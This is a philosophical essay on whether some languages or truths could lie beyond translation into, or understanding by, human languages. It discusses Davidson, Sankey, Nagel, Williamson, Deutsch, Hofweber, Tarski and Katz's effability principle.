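Premise 3 treats understanding as an ability to translate. *Incommensurability, Translation and Understanding* (Sankey 1991) distinguishes translation, a relation between two languages, from understanding, a relation between a speaker and a single language. Translation is possible only if one language can express what the other says. So someone might understand two languages even if one cannot express everything the other can.

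Sankey argues that people can understand a language without translating it. Like the relativist who would learn an alien language by immersion, he cites children and adults who learn a language by living among its speakers. He adds that bilingual people don't convert each sentence into their other language before understanding it, and that if people had to translate a foreign language before they could understand it, nobody could ever have translated one.

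These observations show that understanding is not a process of translating, but premise 3 requires only the ability to put a meaning into one's own words. A child who understands "The milk is hot" has that ability, because the sentence is already in her own words. The bilingual speaker is a better counterexample. Suppose a linguist has learned an alien language by immersion and understands a sentence that has no English equivalent. She can express its meaning in the alien language but not in English, and her understanding does not give English the resources to express it. Kuhn, whom Sankey is defending, said it is an open question whether a person who has learned a new language can translate it into the one she started with.

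Sankey accepts that the linguist could add the alien words to English. Natural languages have no fixed boundaries and constantly borrow from one another, so English could in principle absorb the entire alien vocabulary. But he calls this concession trivial, because a language to which we may add anything can express anything. The linguist would still have discovered a definition gap in English, even if she then filled it.

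Another objection appeals to the principle of charity, which Davidson's interpreter applies by matching the speakers' sentences with sentences of her own. Sankey answers that the linguist can be charitable without translating, by assuming that what the aliens say is mostly true, even if she does not yet know what it means. This assumption does not seem enough to get her started, because it does not tell her what any particular remark means. She has to connect the remark with something that she and the speaker both notice, such as an approaching storm, and she can probably describe a storm in English. Direct learning therefore probably starts with things that both languages can express and reaches the concepts unique to the aliens later. If so, direct learning gives us reason to believe in languages that are partly untranslatable into English, but not in languages that are completely untranslatable.

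For scientific theories, Sankey recommends a different kind of charity. He thinks historians should assume that a past theory's supporters were rational, given the evidence and ideas of their time, but not that the theory was mostly true, because the history of science consists of good false theories giving way to better false ones. The philosopher Peter Achinstein had objected that nobody *has* to learn a theory the way a child learns to speak, because teachers explain most new terms in familiar words. Sankey agrees that a student of science has a much smaller task than a child, but he thinks some terms may have no equivalent outside their theory, and that students can learn those only by working with the theory.

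Direct learning can never provide an example of a complete gap, because anything a person has learned is something people can learn. But it does show that premise 3 is too narrow. At most, understanding a meaning is being able to express it in some language one knows, which may not be the language one started with.

### Truth without translation

Davidson used Convention T to argue that we have no grip on truth for sentences we cannot translate. Scott Soames, whose criticisms Byrne reports, replies that Convention T has no particular connection with English. It requires a translation into the *metalanguage*, the language used to state the theory of truth, which could be any language. Aliens could therefore have a satisfactory theory of truth for their own language, stated in that language, even if nobody could state it in English.

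Davidson had written of translation into "a language we know", so he could answer that we would have no reason to regard the aliens' theory as a theory of *truth*. Sankey tries to supply a reason. Suppose that the linguist who has mastered Alien notices a predicate, "T", which speakers can properly apply to an Alien sentence exactly when they can properly assert the sentence itself. The English word "true" works like this. The linguist can therefore introduce "true-in-Alien" as an English term for the predicate that does in Alien what "true" does in English, even though she cannot state in English the conditions under which each Alien sentence is true.

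Sankey's example depends on someone having learned Alien, so it does not show how we would find a truth predicate in a language no human could learn. But it does suggest that our idea of truth includes a general pattern as well as a collection of English examples. If so, we can at least understand the hypothesis that a language we could never learn has a predicate that fits this pattern.

Sankey also thinks that Davidson's view of truth conflicts with his concession that translation can fail locally. Suppose we can translate all of a foreign language except one sentence. Ordinarily, either that sentence or its negation is true. If "true" applied only to what English can translate, we could not say this until English gained the right word. But the language's speakers can say something true without any change to English. Byrne also notices that if it made sense to call a sentence true only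 when we could translate it, that alone would rule out partial failures of translation, and Davidson would not have needed a separate argument against them.

Wang would deny that we must count either the sentence or its negation as true, since a sentence such as the one about yin may have no truth value for users of another scheme. Wang concludes that Davidson was wrong to measure the distance between schemes by comparing which sentences their users hold true, and that Davidson's arguments about whether we could verify a difference between schemes therefore fail. But we couldn't call gibberish true or false either. We can tell the remark about yin from gibberish only because we can translate so much of what surrounds it.

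### Languages that we could not recognise

Davidson ends his discussion of partial failure by saying that we could never be in a position to judge that others had concepts radically different from ours. It does not follow that nobody has such concepts. Several critics therefore accuse him of *verificationism*, the view that a claim is meaningless unless there is some way to find out whether it is true. Sankey thinks that Davidson confuses a test for recognising a language with an account of what a language is. If languages are, among other things, ways of classifying what there is, an untranslatable language would be one that classifies things in ways that ours cannot. We can understand this description whether or not we could ever confirm that something fits it. Sankey adds that even if we could not understand it, that would not prove that no such languages exist.

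Sankey also denies that we always need to translate a language to recognise it. Travellers can recognise the local language without understanding a word, and people can recognise a code that they cannot break. Gäb (2018), in *Realismus und unübersetzbare Sprachen* ("Realism and Untranslatable Languages"), adds the example of Linear A, an undeciphered script. The number and frequency of its signs, and its use in trade and administration, give us enough reason to think that it records a language.

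An easy reply, which Gäb accepts, is that a language nobody has translated may still be translatable. We might soon be reading Linear A, for example, if somebody found a Cretan equivalent of the Rosetta Stone. Gäb also explains why the travellers' method would probably fail with truly alien speakers. We recognise a conversation because we can see what people are doing, such as greeting a friend or ordering in a café, and once we know that, we have begun to interpret their words. With stranger beings, we might not know where to look. In Olaf Stapledon's novel *Star Maker*, the stars are conscious beings that move voluntarily, although gravity seems to explain their movements. An astronomer who did not know this would have no reason to look for messages in the movements.

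Gäb adopts the philosopher Nicholas Rescher's view that a system is a language if it is used to communicate, such as by transmitting information or coordinating action. If the stars used their movements for this, they would have a language, whether or not any outsider noticed. But we attribute language only to beings we regard as persons, and we judge whether something is a person by how much it resembles us. So we will call something a language only if we could in principle interpret it. Gäb thinks Davidson mistakes this fact about our judgements for a fact about languages. Gäb concludes that incomprehensible languages are possible, but that we could not recognise them as languages.

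Davidson can resist this conclusion without being a verificationist about everything, because he needs only his view that there is no more to meaning than behaviour conveys. On that view, if no interpreter could find meaning in the stars' movements, the movements would have none. But the interpreter need not be human. The stars might interpret one another, and what their movements meant would then be public among stars. Davidson could reply, as he did about the Saturnian translators, that we would have no grounds for calling this interpretation. That is true, but it again concerns our grounds for calling it interpretation, not whether it is interpretation.

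Byrne suggests a more charitable reading, on which Davidson assumes only that a convincing case that translation could fail must show that we could have good evidence of its failing. Suppose the Saturnians produce orderly strings of symbols that we cannot translate, however hard we try. We could show that a string was meaningful by finding out whether it was true. But if we could find that out only by translating it, we could never show that it was both meaningful and untranslatable. Byrne admits that this argument is too sketchy to be convincing, since we might find some other kind of evidence. On this reading, Davidson challenges anyone who thinks untranslatable languages are possible to say why, but he does not show that they are impossible.

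One of Gäb's answers is that some languages are already partly incomprehensible to us, and that total incomprehensibility differs only in degree. His example is Homeric Greek, whose words *thymos*, *phrenes* and *psyche* divide the soul in a way that modern German cannot reproduce. This is not a strong reason, because scholars have learned to use the Greek words. German therefore has definition gaps here, and no number of definition gaps adds up to a complete gap.

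### Mini-English

Byrne finds a better answer in a passage from Soames. *Mini-English* is English without some block of vocabulary that the remaining words cannot define, such as its colour words or the terms of set theory. There could be people who spoke only Mini-English and lacked the concepts to understand the rest of English. One of them might repeat Davidson's argument against partial failures of translation and conclude that every language is fully translatable into Mini-English. We know this is false, so the argument must be flawed. Byrne cautions that it takes a further, not entirely straightforward step to show that some other scheme could exceed ours as ours exceeds theirs.

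We can use Mini-English to see which parts of the original argument are sound. A Mini-English philosopher could truly say that she does not understand any meaning she cannot put into words, and so cannot explain it to anyone. She could add that she would have no good grounds for calling something a language if she could not begin to interpret any of it. We can say the same about ourselves. But she would be wrong to infer that Mini-English can express every meaning, so we cannot infer from the same premises that English can, or even that every meaning can be expressed in some language humans could learn.

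Byrne leaves open whether a language could be *wholly* untranslatable. If the Saturnians have a language, they are presumably rational agents with beliefs and desires, and perhaps all such agents must share some of our concepts, such as those of basic logic. Every language would then be at least partly translatable into ours.

Hofweber defends the conclusion of the original argument without relying on translation. "My daughter wants a unicorn" implies "My daughter wants something", although there are no unicorns. Hofweber thinks the second sentence amounts to a very long disjunction (she wants a unicorn, or she wants a pony, or she wants a boat, and so on for every phrase that could fill the gap), and that "something" does not pick out an object here. If "some proposition" works in the same way, then "we cannot express some proposition" means that we cannot express that snow is white, or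 we cannot express that grass is green, and so on for every sentence of our language. Every part of this disjunction is false, so the whole is false. Hofweber accepts the consequence that no aliens could represent more facts than we can.

Hofweber acknowledges that his opponents will find this extreme, and it rests on an account of words like "something" and "that" which philosophers of language still dispute. Mini-English gives another reason for doubt. If his account also holds for Mini-English, its speakers are right when they say, in their own language, that they can express every proposition. But we can still say many things about sets or colours that they cannot. There might be aliens who stand to us as we stand to Mini-English speakers. Hofweber would deny that these aliens' additional thoughts were propositions, but a Mini-English philosopher could say the same about our set theory.

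## Could another mind exceed ours as ours exceeds a child's?

Speakers of Mini-English could presumably learn English, so their gaps may be only definition gaps. A complete gap requires people who could not learn the missing concepts from any lesson. Thomas Nagel describes such people in chapter 6 of *The View from Nowhere* (1986), where he argues against the view that whatever exists must be something we could conceive of.

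### The permanent nine-year-olds

Nagel attacks the view that everything is *possibly* conceivable by us. As Edward (2009) explains in *Nagel on Conceivability*, this view is less extravagant than it sounds, because it allows that there are things nobody has thought of and things nobody is yet able to think of. Someone who has never seen snow may be unable to conceive of it falling, but it is still possibly conceivable by her, because she will be able to conceive of it once somebody shows her a snowfall. On Edward's reading, "us" covers anyone whose mental faculties are not dramatically better or worse than Nagel's own. A person whose mind improved enormously might conceive of new things, but she would no longer be one of us.

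People who have a mental age of nine all their lives cannot understand much of our mathematics, even when taught. Nagel asks us to imagine people who exceed us as we exceed this group, and who might therefore understand truths that we never could. If a philosopher in the group argued, as Davidson does, that no truth lies beyond their language, a neighbour who suspected she was wrong would be right, even though he could not give a counterexample.

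Nagel thinks his opponents assume that general ideas, such as existing or being true, reach no further than our specific ideas of the things that can exist or be true. On this premise, if we can say that something exists, we must also be able to conceive of everything else about it. The nine-year-olds seem to be a counterexample, because they know what it is for something to be true, but many things are true that they will never understand.

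Edward objects that Nagel has explained only why the premise is hard to believe, which its defenders already know. They depart from common sense because they think they have good reasons, and Nagel never discusses Davidson's reason, which came from Tarski's work on truth. Edward compares this to arguing against determinism by explaining why people believe in free will. Nagel did leave out Tarski, but his example is stronger than Edward allows. If an argument about the nature of truth showed that every truth is within our reach, it would apparently also show that every truth is within the nine-year-olds' reach, and we know that it isn't. Anyone who accepts the argument has to say what we have that the nine-year-olds lack.

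### A child who knows every word

Edward gives his own example. A child who knows how to play chess is watching a game when one player resigns. She asks why, and the players tell her that the winner could have forced checkmate in four moves. They explain how, then show her on the board, but she can't follow, and tests reveal that she can follow only simpler cases. Edward restates the example briefly in *Thomas Nagel's view that Davidson is an idealist*, saying that she understands a checkmate in two moves but that the justifications for a checkmate in four are too long for her. Yet those justifications involve only kings, moves and other things she has concepts of. A language can therefore express truths that some of its speakers could never understand.

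Edward uses the example to defend Davidson against Nagel's charge of idealism, the view that what exists depends on what we can conceive. Davidson claimed that any truth stated in another language can be translated into ours, but this does not imply that we would understand the translation. Superior beings might translate their discoveries into English sentences that they could follow and we could not. Davidson can therefore admit that some things are inconceivable to us.

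The two claims are different, but the chess player is unlike Nagel's nine-year-olds. She has every concept she needs and might follow the explanation if her memory were better, so her difficulty is like the difficulty of stating the distances between all the grains of sand. The nine-year-olds lack mathematical concepts and cannot acquire them, and Edward gives no reason to think that our mathematics could be put into words they know. His defence also leaves it unclear who could confirm a translation. If no English speaker can understand the superior beings' English sentences, we have only their word that these sentences translate anything, and Davidson refused to take the Saturnians' word for that.

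### Martians who speak English

The philosopher Timothy Williamson published a similar argument in 1987. *Untranslatable Languages* (Mantykoski, 2006) reports it and tries to answer it. Williamson supposes that cats can think some simple thoughts, but that their brains are not capable of thinking about complex numbers. He says creatures could evolve whose thoughts are "as closed to us as ours are to cats". His examples are superintelligent Martians who have learned English and tell us that "only their more jejune expressions" have English equivalents.

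The Martians' fluency matters because Davidson had asked how we could recognise an untranslatable language as a language. We can talk to them about the weather, and human languages might even be a fragment of Martian. We would have good evidence that they are speakers, and they would tell us that most of what they say to one another is beyond us.

Williamson concludes that Davidson faces a dilemma. Either "true" applies only to what human beings could express, or any speaker of any language can in principle express every truth. In the first case, Davidson has described a notion of truth tied to human abilities, and the Martians could have another. In the second, truth has no special connection with us, but all speakers would be potentially omniscient, which Williamson considers absurd.

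Mantykoski accepts potential omniscience and finds it harmless, since many sober scientists hope to uncover all the secrets of the universe. Whether we are clever enough to succeed is a separate question, and he answers "probably not". He could have added that being able to state every truth is far from knowing every truth.

Mantykoski's main reply is that the Martians' words could join English. Many English speakers will never understand a research article on quantum chromodynamics, the theory of the force that binds quarks together, and some may be biologically incapable of it, but the article is still in English. Williamson had anticipated something like this reply. People who cannot tell elms from beeches can still talk about elms because they rely on experts, but they at least know that an elm is a kind of tree. Williamson thinks a Martian concept would be more like that of a *Hausdorff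 space*, a notion from topology that most people know nothing about. Mantykoski accepts the comparison but draws the opposite conclusion, since "Hausdorff space" is an English expression even though few people understand it.

He supports this by distinguishing intelligence from rationality. Rationality, in his sense, is the ability to see how utterances bear on one another and on the surroundings that speaker and hearer share. Every language user is rational, and rationality, unlike intelligence, does not come in degrees. The Martians are more intelligent than we are but no more rational, so we could in principle learn their language by using the principle of charity, starting with the features of the environment that we both notice. We could then learn their abstract concepts "through description and definition".

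Description and definition will not take us that far, because they only abbreviate what English can already express. If the Martians' concepts go beyond English, their teachers would need some sample or experience to point to, and we would have to be able to notice it. The Martian words also differ from "Hausdorff space", which thousands of people have learned to use with understanding. If no human could come to understand the Martian words, adding them to English would give us the villagers' borrowed "red" with no prospect of seeing the berries. Mantykoski concedes that parts of "Martian English" would be as opaque to us as Martian was, but he calls such limits practical and philosophically uninteresting. That is reasonable if we only lack memory and processing speed, but his argument gives no reason to think this is all we lack.

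He also considers sensory differences. Suppose a community of colour-blind people has one word, "gred", for everything that is red or green. They would say that all gred things have the same colour, which is false. Mantykoski thinks they would change their minds when they saw how good other people were at finding strawberries. They probably would, but like the villagers, they still wouldn't know what the difference looks like.

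Mantykoski has another reply in case the Martians really are to us as we are to cats. Davidson held that creatures without language have no thoughts, so a cat does not have even simple ones. If the Martians are superior to us in that way, they have a "superlanguage" that expresses superthoughts and supertruths. This superlanguage is not a language and does not involve truth in the ordinary sense, just as our dealings with our pets do not involve language on the pets' side. Mantykoski thinks Williamson went wrong by moving from a difference in intelligence to a difference in kind.

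This reply would also answer a review of Nagel's book in The New York Review of Books, which compares us to a dog that cannot understand calculus. It does not apply to the nine-year-olds, because they can talk. It also succeeds by restricting the meaning of the word "language", which Davidson had declined to do.

Suppose that the Martians advise a city not to build a dam in a certain valley, but can explain why only in the difficult part of their language. If Mantykoski's main reply is right, their explanation could in principle be expressed in English. If the explanation belongs to a superlanguage, it is not even true, strictly speaking. In both cases no engineer can understand it, so the city has the same problem. His distinctions may therefore save Davidson's theory of meaning, but they would not help someone who had to deal with the Martians to understand them.

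### Built-in limits and universal explainers

One could also argue for limits from the nature of minds, without imagining superior ones. The philosopher Jerry Fodor thought that our constitution restricts the kinds of problem we can solve, which he calls "epistemic boundedness" in *Modularity of Mind* (1983). Our concepts could be one such restriction, since nobody can entertain a hypothesis that their concepts cannot express. The paper *Epistemic boundedness* (1993) calls this semantic boundedness and adds three other kinds. A mind might have the right concepts but be unable to combine them (syntactic), never hit on the right hypothesis (abductive), or run out of memory, like the child at the chessboard (implementational). Only a lack of concepts or of ways to combine them would produce a complete gap.

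McGinn calls a type of mind *cognitively closed* to a property if its ways of forming concepts cannot lead it to grasp that property. He thinks that some natural property of the brain explains consciousness, and that the mind-body problem seems so hard because human minds are closed to that property. This fits awkwardly with his claim that we cannot form the concept of a radically alien scheme, because here he identifies something he believes to be inconceivable by describing what it does, and expects his readers to understand him.

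Centuries of bafflement over a problem are weak evidence of cognitive closure. *Psychological Closure Does Not Entail Cognitive Closure* (2017) objects that McGinn needs to show that a true theory is inaccessible to us in principle. We may still be able to state a theory that never feels satisfying. Many physicists find quantum mechanics baffling, yet they can write it down and use it.

The physicist David Deutsch argues that human beings can explain anything that is explicable. *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, a forum post, quotes the argument from his book *The Beginning of Infinity*. Deutsch is responding to the astrophysicist Martin Rees, who suggested that parts of reality may be beyond our brains, as quantum theory is beyond a chimpanzee's. Deutsch replies that if our brains lack speed or memory, we can make up for it with computers, as we long have with pencil and paper.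 Our brains and computers are universal, meaning that with enough time and memory they can carry out any computation that any other computer can. If our brains are supposed to lack something else, he says, then Rees is claiming that the world is not explicable. Deutsch regards that as an appeal to the supernatural, no better than explaining the seasons by the myth of Persephone.

Readers of the post objected that computing is not understanding. One said that, given unlimited paper and time, he could probably work out a value of the Ackermann function, which grows extraordinarily fast, but could not make any sense of the result. Another replied that Deutsch does not equate the two. He treats being a universal *explainer* as more than being a universal computer. So our brains being universal computers does not show that we can explain everything, and Deutsch needs a separate argument for that.

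The comparison with Persephone does not supply one, because it treats "no human being could explain this" as if it meant "this has no explanation". The nine-year-olds will never understand calculus, but calculus is not supernatural. Deutsch would presumably say that minds like ours have crossed a threshold. In Nautilus' *Are We Important to the Universe?*, he contrasts explanatory knowledge, which he calls universal, with the knowledge in genes, which extends only to things that affected whether a gene was passed on. He also guesses that humans gained the relevant abilities in a single jump. This is at least an answer to the question of what we have that simpler minds lack.

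The threshold for universal learning is hard to locate. DragonGod, a forum writer, held that humans are already universal learners and that even a much more capable AI would differ from us only in degree. A reader asked whether someone with an IQ of 70 is a universal learner, and then asked the same about 80 and 90. If there is a sharp boundary, someone should be able to say roughly where it falls and why. Otherwise universality comes in degrees, and there may be room for minds more universal than ours. Another reader pointed out that a system of numerals can be unlimited without being complete. With ours, we can write any whole number, however large, but we can't write a half until someone adds fractions.

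One consideration in Deutsch's favor is that people never seem to run into anything they cannot describe. If the world were full of truths beyond human thought, it would be odd that no scientist had ever come up against one.

### Why the inexpressible would stay hidden

Besides an argument from counting, Hofweber gives three reasons to expect that some truths are completely ineffable. First, our minds evolved to deal with stable, medium-sized objects that we needed to eat or avoid, and it would be surprising if such minds could represent everything about a reality that is very different at small scales. Second, a honeybee can represent where the nectar is but not that there is an economic crisis in Greece, and we can imagine aliens who would look down on us as we look down on the bee. Third, what is true seems to be a separate matter from what people can represent. If the two coincided exactly,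 that would need an explanation, and none is obvious.

The bee comparison is open to Mantykoski's objection, since a bee may have no thoughts at all. Hofweber allows that the bee's states may only carry information, as a thermometer's do, without representing any proposition. He thinks the comparison still holds, because the aliens could represent propositions that we can't, even if they also had higher forms of representation. The argument from evolution doesn't depend on animals having thoughts, but it is suggestive at best, since minds that evolved to find food have also worked out a good deal about the world at very small scales.

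Hofweber offers an analogy to explain why we never encounter the ineffable. In it, the integers can think, and their language has names for all the integers and signs for addition, subtraction and multiplication. Applying any of these operations to two integers gives another integer, so they can state the answer to any question they can ask, such as what 7 times 8 is. They would naturally conclude that there are no other numbers. But there are infinitely many fractions between any two integers, and they would discover these only if they had division.

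According to what Hofweber calls the *sub-algebra hypothesis*, we may be in the same position. If we can represent an event, we can generally represent its cause, and if we can represent a fact, we can generally represent its explanation. Our inquiries would then lead from one expressible fact to another, even if there were many inexpressible facts. Those facts would matter to someone asking about reality as a whole, but not to someone asking why the sky is blue or who ate her apple. For example, we might find it obvious that everything is material only because the material part is all we can represent. Hofweber (2021) calls this kind of worry the Dark Vision in *Why Our Natural Languages Are Ideal Languages for Metaphysics*.

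The analogy shows that our failure to encounter inexpressible truths is poor evidence against them, but it gives no evidence for them. If causes and explanations never lead out of our sub-algebra, then we can state whatever explains why the dam would fail. Oddly, if the Martians kept finding that they couldn't express their thoughts about dams in our language, that would be a sign that the hypothesis was false.

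### If facts are not things

All of Hofweber's arguments assume that facts exist independently of us and that we might be able to represent only some of them. He calls this picture *externalism*. It goes with the view that a clause such as "that snow is white" refers to something, as a name does. Hofweber thinks this is probably wrong. A woman who fears that her mother will find out is worried about her mother, while a woman who fears *the fact* that her mother will find out is afraid of a fact. If "that her mother will find out" and "the fact that her mother will find out" named the same thing, it should not matter which of them we used.

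On the rival picture, *internalism*, such clauses name nothing, and talk of "every fact" only generalises over the sentences of our own language, as in his treatment of "something". Hofweber's three reasons then lose their force. The match between the facts and what we can represent is not an unexplained coincidence, because the two were never separate. Evolution may have given us a rigid way of thinking, but that does not make us miss any facts. And nobody could represent facts that we cannot, as we represent facts that a bee cannot. Hofweber notes that this conclusion resembles Davidson's, but he draws it from what we do when we talk about propositions, without a theory of how to interpret speakers.

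Hofweber denies that this is a trick, though it may look like one. He compares it to a man saying that he owns everything, then explaining that by "everything" he means all his own things. The man has restricted the word to a small part of what there is, but on Hofweber's view there is no larger domain of facts from which Hofweber has left some out.

Hofweber accepts the label of idealist, against which Edward tried to defend Davidson. His view, which he calls *conceptual idealism*, is that the range of propositions, that is, what there is to be true or false, depends on us. Which of those propositions are true does not, in general, depend on us. He also rejects the claim that objects depend on our minds, since there were electrons long before there were people. He says that whether conceptual idealism is correct depends on a largely empirical question about how we use phrases like "the fact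 that".

He also considers someone who drops the word "truth" and says that the aliens surpass us in truth\*, a related thing for which we have no word. He answers that truth\* is not truth, so this is no limit on what we can represent conceptually. He readily agrees that the aliens might outdo us in many other ways, such as by building better spaceships and conquering the Earth. Mantykoski treats supertruth similarly. But if the aliens' states of mind guided them in building spaceships as our beliefs guide us in building bridges, we would have good reason to want to know what those states were, whether or not we could call them true.

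## In what sense did Tarski and Katz call natural languages universal?

Mantykoski's main answer to the Martians was that English could adopt their words. Tarski had described everyday language in a similar way in his 1933 monograph on the concept of truth. He wrote that it "is not something finished, closed, or bounded by clear limits". No rule determines which words people may add to it, and those words "in a certain sense already belong to it potentially". Tarski called everyday language *universal*, and thought it would go against the spirit of that language if another language had a word that it could not translate. Enos points out that this is stronger than saying that languages grow, since on Tarski's view English in a sense already contains words that its speakers have yet to adopt.

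### Why Tarski made the remark

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alfred Tarski* (2006), Tarski's monograph presents a method for defining truth in formalized languages, such as one for stating theorems about classes. Tarski did not apply the method to everyday language because he considered everyday language universal. People who can talk about anything can also call the sentence they are uttering false, which produces the liar paradox.

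In his 1969 article *Truth and Proof*, Tarski says that everyday language is supposed to be able to express whatever any language can express, and that it keeps expanding to do so. In particular, it is *semantically* universal, meaning that it has names for its own expressions, which we form with quotation marks, and words such as "truth" and "designation" that relate expressions to what they are about. A language for chemistry needs words such as "element" and "molecule", but it does not have to include names for sentences.

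Only semantic universality leads to the paradox. Tarski's argument would still work even if there were many things English could not express, as long as English speakers could call English sentences true or false. So he didn't need the broader claim, and he offers no linguistic evidence for it. He may only have been describing what people expect of everyday language, since he says it is "intended" to be universal, and a language that has to keep expanding does not yet express everything.

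Even the broader claim only compares everyday language with other languages. If God had thoughts that no language could express, everyday language could still be universal in Tarski's sense. Davidson doubted that natural languages are universal. *A truth predicate in the object language* quotes him as calling the claim "suspect" now that we know it leads to paradox. His doubt is consistent with his rejection of untranslatable languages, because other languages could be mostly translatable into ours even if ours could not express everything.

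A language to which people may add any word can trivially express anything, as Sankey said of an English that absorbed the whole Alien vocabulary. The linguist Edward Keenan, Katz's main critic in the 1970s, similarly objected that if translators may invent words, the claim that all languages have the same expressive power becomes the claim that people can add to them until they do. Enos replies that this too is a substantial claim. Bees dance to tell one another where to find food, and no additions to the dance would enable them to discuss religion. The reply is right if the new words have to be ones that the language's users could learn. But then calling everyday language universal means denying that it has complete gaps, and Tarski gives no reason to think it has none.

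### Katz's three principles

Katz defended universality at much greater length. In work published from 1972 onwards, he put forward two principles about languages, and he distinguished them from a third, about speakers:

- *Effability*: for each proposition, every natural language has a sentence that expresses it.
- *Translatability*: for any two natural languages, and any sense of any sentence in the first, some sentence in the second also has that sense.
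- *Expressibility*: for each thought, some utterance of a natural language expresses it.

Katz here uses "thought" to mean a particular mental occurrence. If two people think that seven is prime, they have two thoughts but think the same proposition. He believed that expressibility would hold only for ideal speakers, because real ones have limited memories. Few people can understand "The mouse the cat the dog chased caught squeaked", although it is built by the same rule as "The mouse the cat caught squeaked". On Katz's view, such failures reflect speakers' limitations and have no bearing on which sentences their language contains.

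Translatability follows from effability. If effability is true and an English sentence expresses a proposition, Hungarian has a sentence that expresses the same proposition. The two sentences therefore share a sense, and the same argument applies to any other sentence and any other pair of languages. So if even one sentence of one natural language had no translation in another, both principles would be false. But effability does not follow from translatability, because all natural languages might lack sentences for the same propositions.

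Katz also held that adding a finite number of words to a language does not turn it into a different language. He could therefore answer the Diet Pepsi example by saying that Ancient Greek had a definition gap, but that its speakers could have filled it and still been speaking Greek. So Katz, like Tarski, counts a language as able to express whatever its speakers could make it express.

### Propositions as sentence meanings

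Effability is about propositions, so Katz needed to say what they are. He argued that a proposition is the meaning of a sentence, just as water is H₂O. His evidence was that logicians and linguists describe the same facts in different terms. A logician would say "Charles drinks procrastination" expresses no proposition, and a linguist would say it has no meaning. We can replace "Charles drinks prune juice" with "Prune juice is drunk by Charles" in an argument without affecting its logic, and a linguist would call the two sentences synonymous. If a sentence expresses two propositions, a linguist calls it ambiguous. Katz thought the simplest explanation of these parallels was that logicians and linguists are talking about the same things.

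Identifying propositions with sentence meanings would make effability true by definition if propositions had no independent description, since every sentence meaning is the meaning of some sentence. *Completeness and limitation of natural languages* (2011), a later defence of the view that people can say whatever they can think, describes a similar circle, in which the view would be empty because "thought" just meant whatever language expresses. Katz avoids the circle by describing propositions independently, as all the thoughts that it is in principle possible to think. But his parallels support only half of what he needs. All his examples are sentences, so they suggest that the meaning of every declarative sentence is a proposition, but not that every proposition is the meaning of a sentence, which is what effability requires.

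### Sameness of meaning

To decide whether one sentence translates another, we need a test for sameness of meaning. On Katz's test, two senses are the same if and only if they have all the same semantic properties and stand in the same semantic relations to the same sentences. His list of these properties and relations includes synonymy, anomaly, redundancy, analyticity and entailment, and he left later theorists free to extend it. In *Common Sense in Semantics*, Katz (1982) illustrates how a property could qualify for the list, using the example that "naked nude" is redundant and "naked nudist" is not. Redundancy belongs on the list because we can define it using synonymy: a phrase like "naked nude" is redundant when it means the same as its main word alone. Rhyme doesn't belong on the list because it depends on sound.

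Enos notices that the list contains synonymy, the relation that the test is supposed to define, and suggests removing it. Entailment also has to be restricted. "Albert is a black cat" entails "Albert is a cat", so any translation of the first sentence should entail a translation of the second. But in standard logic, a sentence also entails every necessary truth, including theorems about logic itself. If translations had to preserve all these consequences, nobody could translate "Albert is a black cat" into a language without technical terms for logic. Katz therefore counts only consequences that follow from a sentence's meaning without any steps of logical reasoning.

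The test is strict about meaning, but a translation has to share only one sense with the original. "Flying planes can be dangerous" may be about piloting planes or about planes in flight, and Katz would accept a French sentence that is only about piloting. He also conceded that translations often fail to preserve grammar, sound or connotation. A Polish version of "The rain in Spain falls mainly in the plain" loses the rhyme, but this does not count against translatability.

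Katz allows linguists to use evidence that Davidson's radical interpreter does not have. Quine imagined a linguist who hears people say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears, and argued that their behaviour could not settle whether the word means "rabbit" or "undetached rabbit part". Katz replies that the linguist can ask a bilingual speaker whether "gavagai" stands to "rabbit" as "finger" stands to "hand". Quine would object that this assumes the linguist and the bilingual speaker understand such questions the same way. Katz admits this, but thinks any science may begin with such assumptions and see whether they lead to a successful theory.

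Katz's method gives more weight than Davidson's to what bilingual speakers report. If Williamson's Martians, who are bilingual, told a linguist that most of what they say to one another has no synonymous English sentence, the linguist would have some evidence against effability. Katz could reply that the Martians had not thought of the right English sentences, or that English lacked only a few words. But he could not dismiss their report merely because nobody could translate the Martian sentences.

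### Katz's case for effability

Katz said surprisingly little in favour of effability itself. He first appealed to everyday experience, saying that speakers almost always find a sentence for what they are thinking, and that when they fail, people blame the speaker and not the language. Keenan replied that everyone has had trouble putting thoughts into words, and reminded readers of the papers they had never finished. He asked how Katz knew that the fault lay with the writers and not with their language. Keenan also quoted a poem by T'ao Ch'ien in which the poet tries to express a deep meaning and cannot find the words.

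Keenan proposed the weaker principle that people can express anything thinkable precisely enough for efficient communication. He thought that languages have to be ambiguous to be efficient. "John told Bill that he was sick" does not specify who was sick, but the hearer usually knows, and no known language marks every pronoun to show whom it refers to. Different languages leave different things to context, so Keenan expected exact translation to fail sometimes. The pronoun example does not by itself show a limit on what English can express, because a speaker can instead say "John told Bill that John was sick". Keenan needs cases in which a language has no such alternative, and he looked for them in his fieldwork.

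Katz also argued that without evidence of a limit on what languages can express, it would be arbitrary to assume one. *Words, Propositions, Reference and Meaning*, a more recent defence of effability, says that nobody can prove the principle but that a single counterexample would refute it, and nobody has yet found one. But linguists can find counterexamples only by comparing languages, where a failed translation could show that one language expresses a proposition that another does not. If every human language lacked the Martians' concepts, all human languages could be perfectly translatable into one another and effability would still be false. So even if every attempted counterexample from fieldwork fails, this gives little support to effability. Without evidence, assuming that there is no limit is no less arbitrary than assuming that there is one, so we should leave the question open.

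Katz next argued from biology that it is natural for human beings, with their creative intellects, to have a means of communication that suits them, just as animals with simpler minds have simpler signals. Enos calls this something of a non sequitur, since language could suit human thought well without being a perfect instrument for it. The argument also shows, at best, that people can say whatever they can think, whereas effability concerns every possible thought, human or not.

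Katz's last argument drew on a theory of concepts. Phoneticians describe speech sounds as combinations of a small number of features, such as whether a sound is nasal. Katz tried to describe meanings in a similar way. He broke down the meaning of the verb "chase", for example, into physical activity, fast movement, following something and the purpose of catching it. He thought that people are born with the basic features, and that combinations of them could represent every proposition. He never argued for this last claim, and admitted that he had only a sketch of an explanation.

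The comparison with sounds, however, suggests that people may be unable to form every possible concept by combining the features of human meanings. As Enos notes, no language uses all the sounds that people can make, let alone all possible sounds. People cannot produce a bat's ultrasonic calls by combining the features of human speech. Similarly, Hofweber's integers could combine their numbers in endless ways without ever getting a half.

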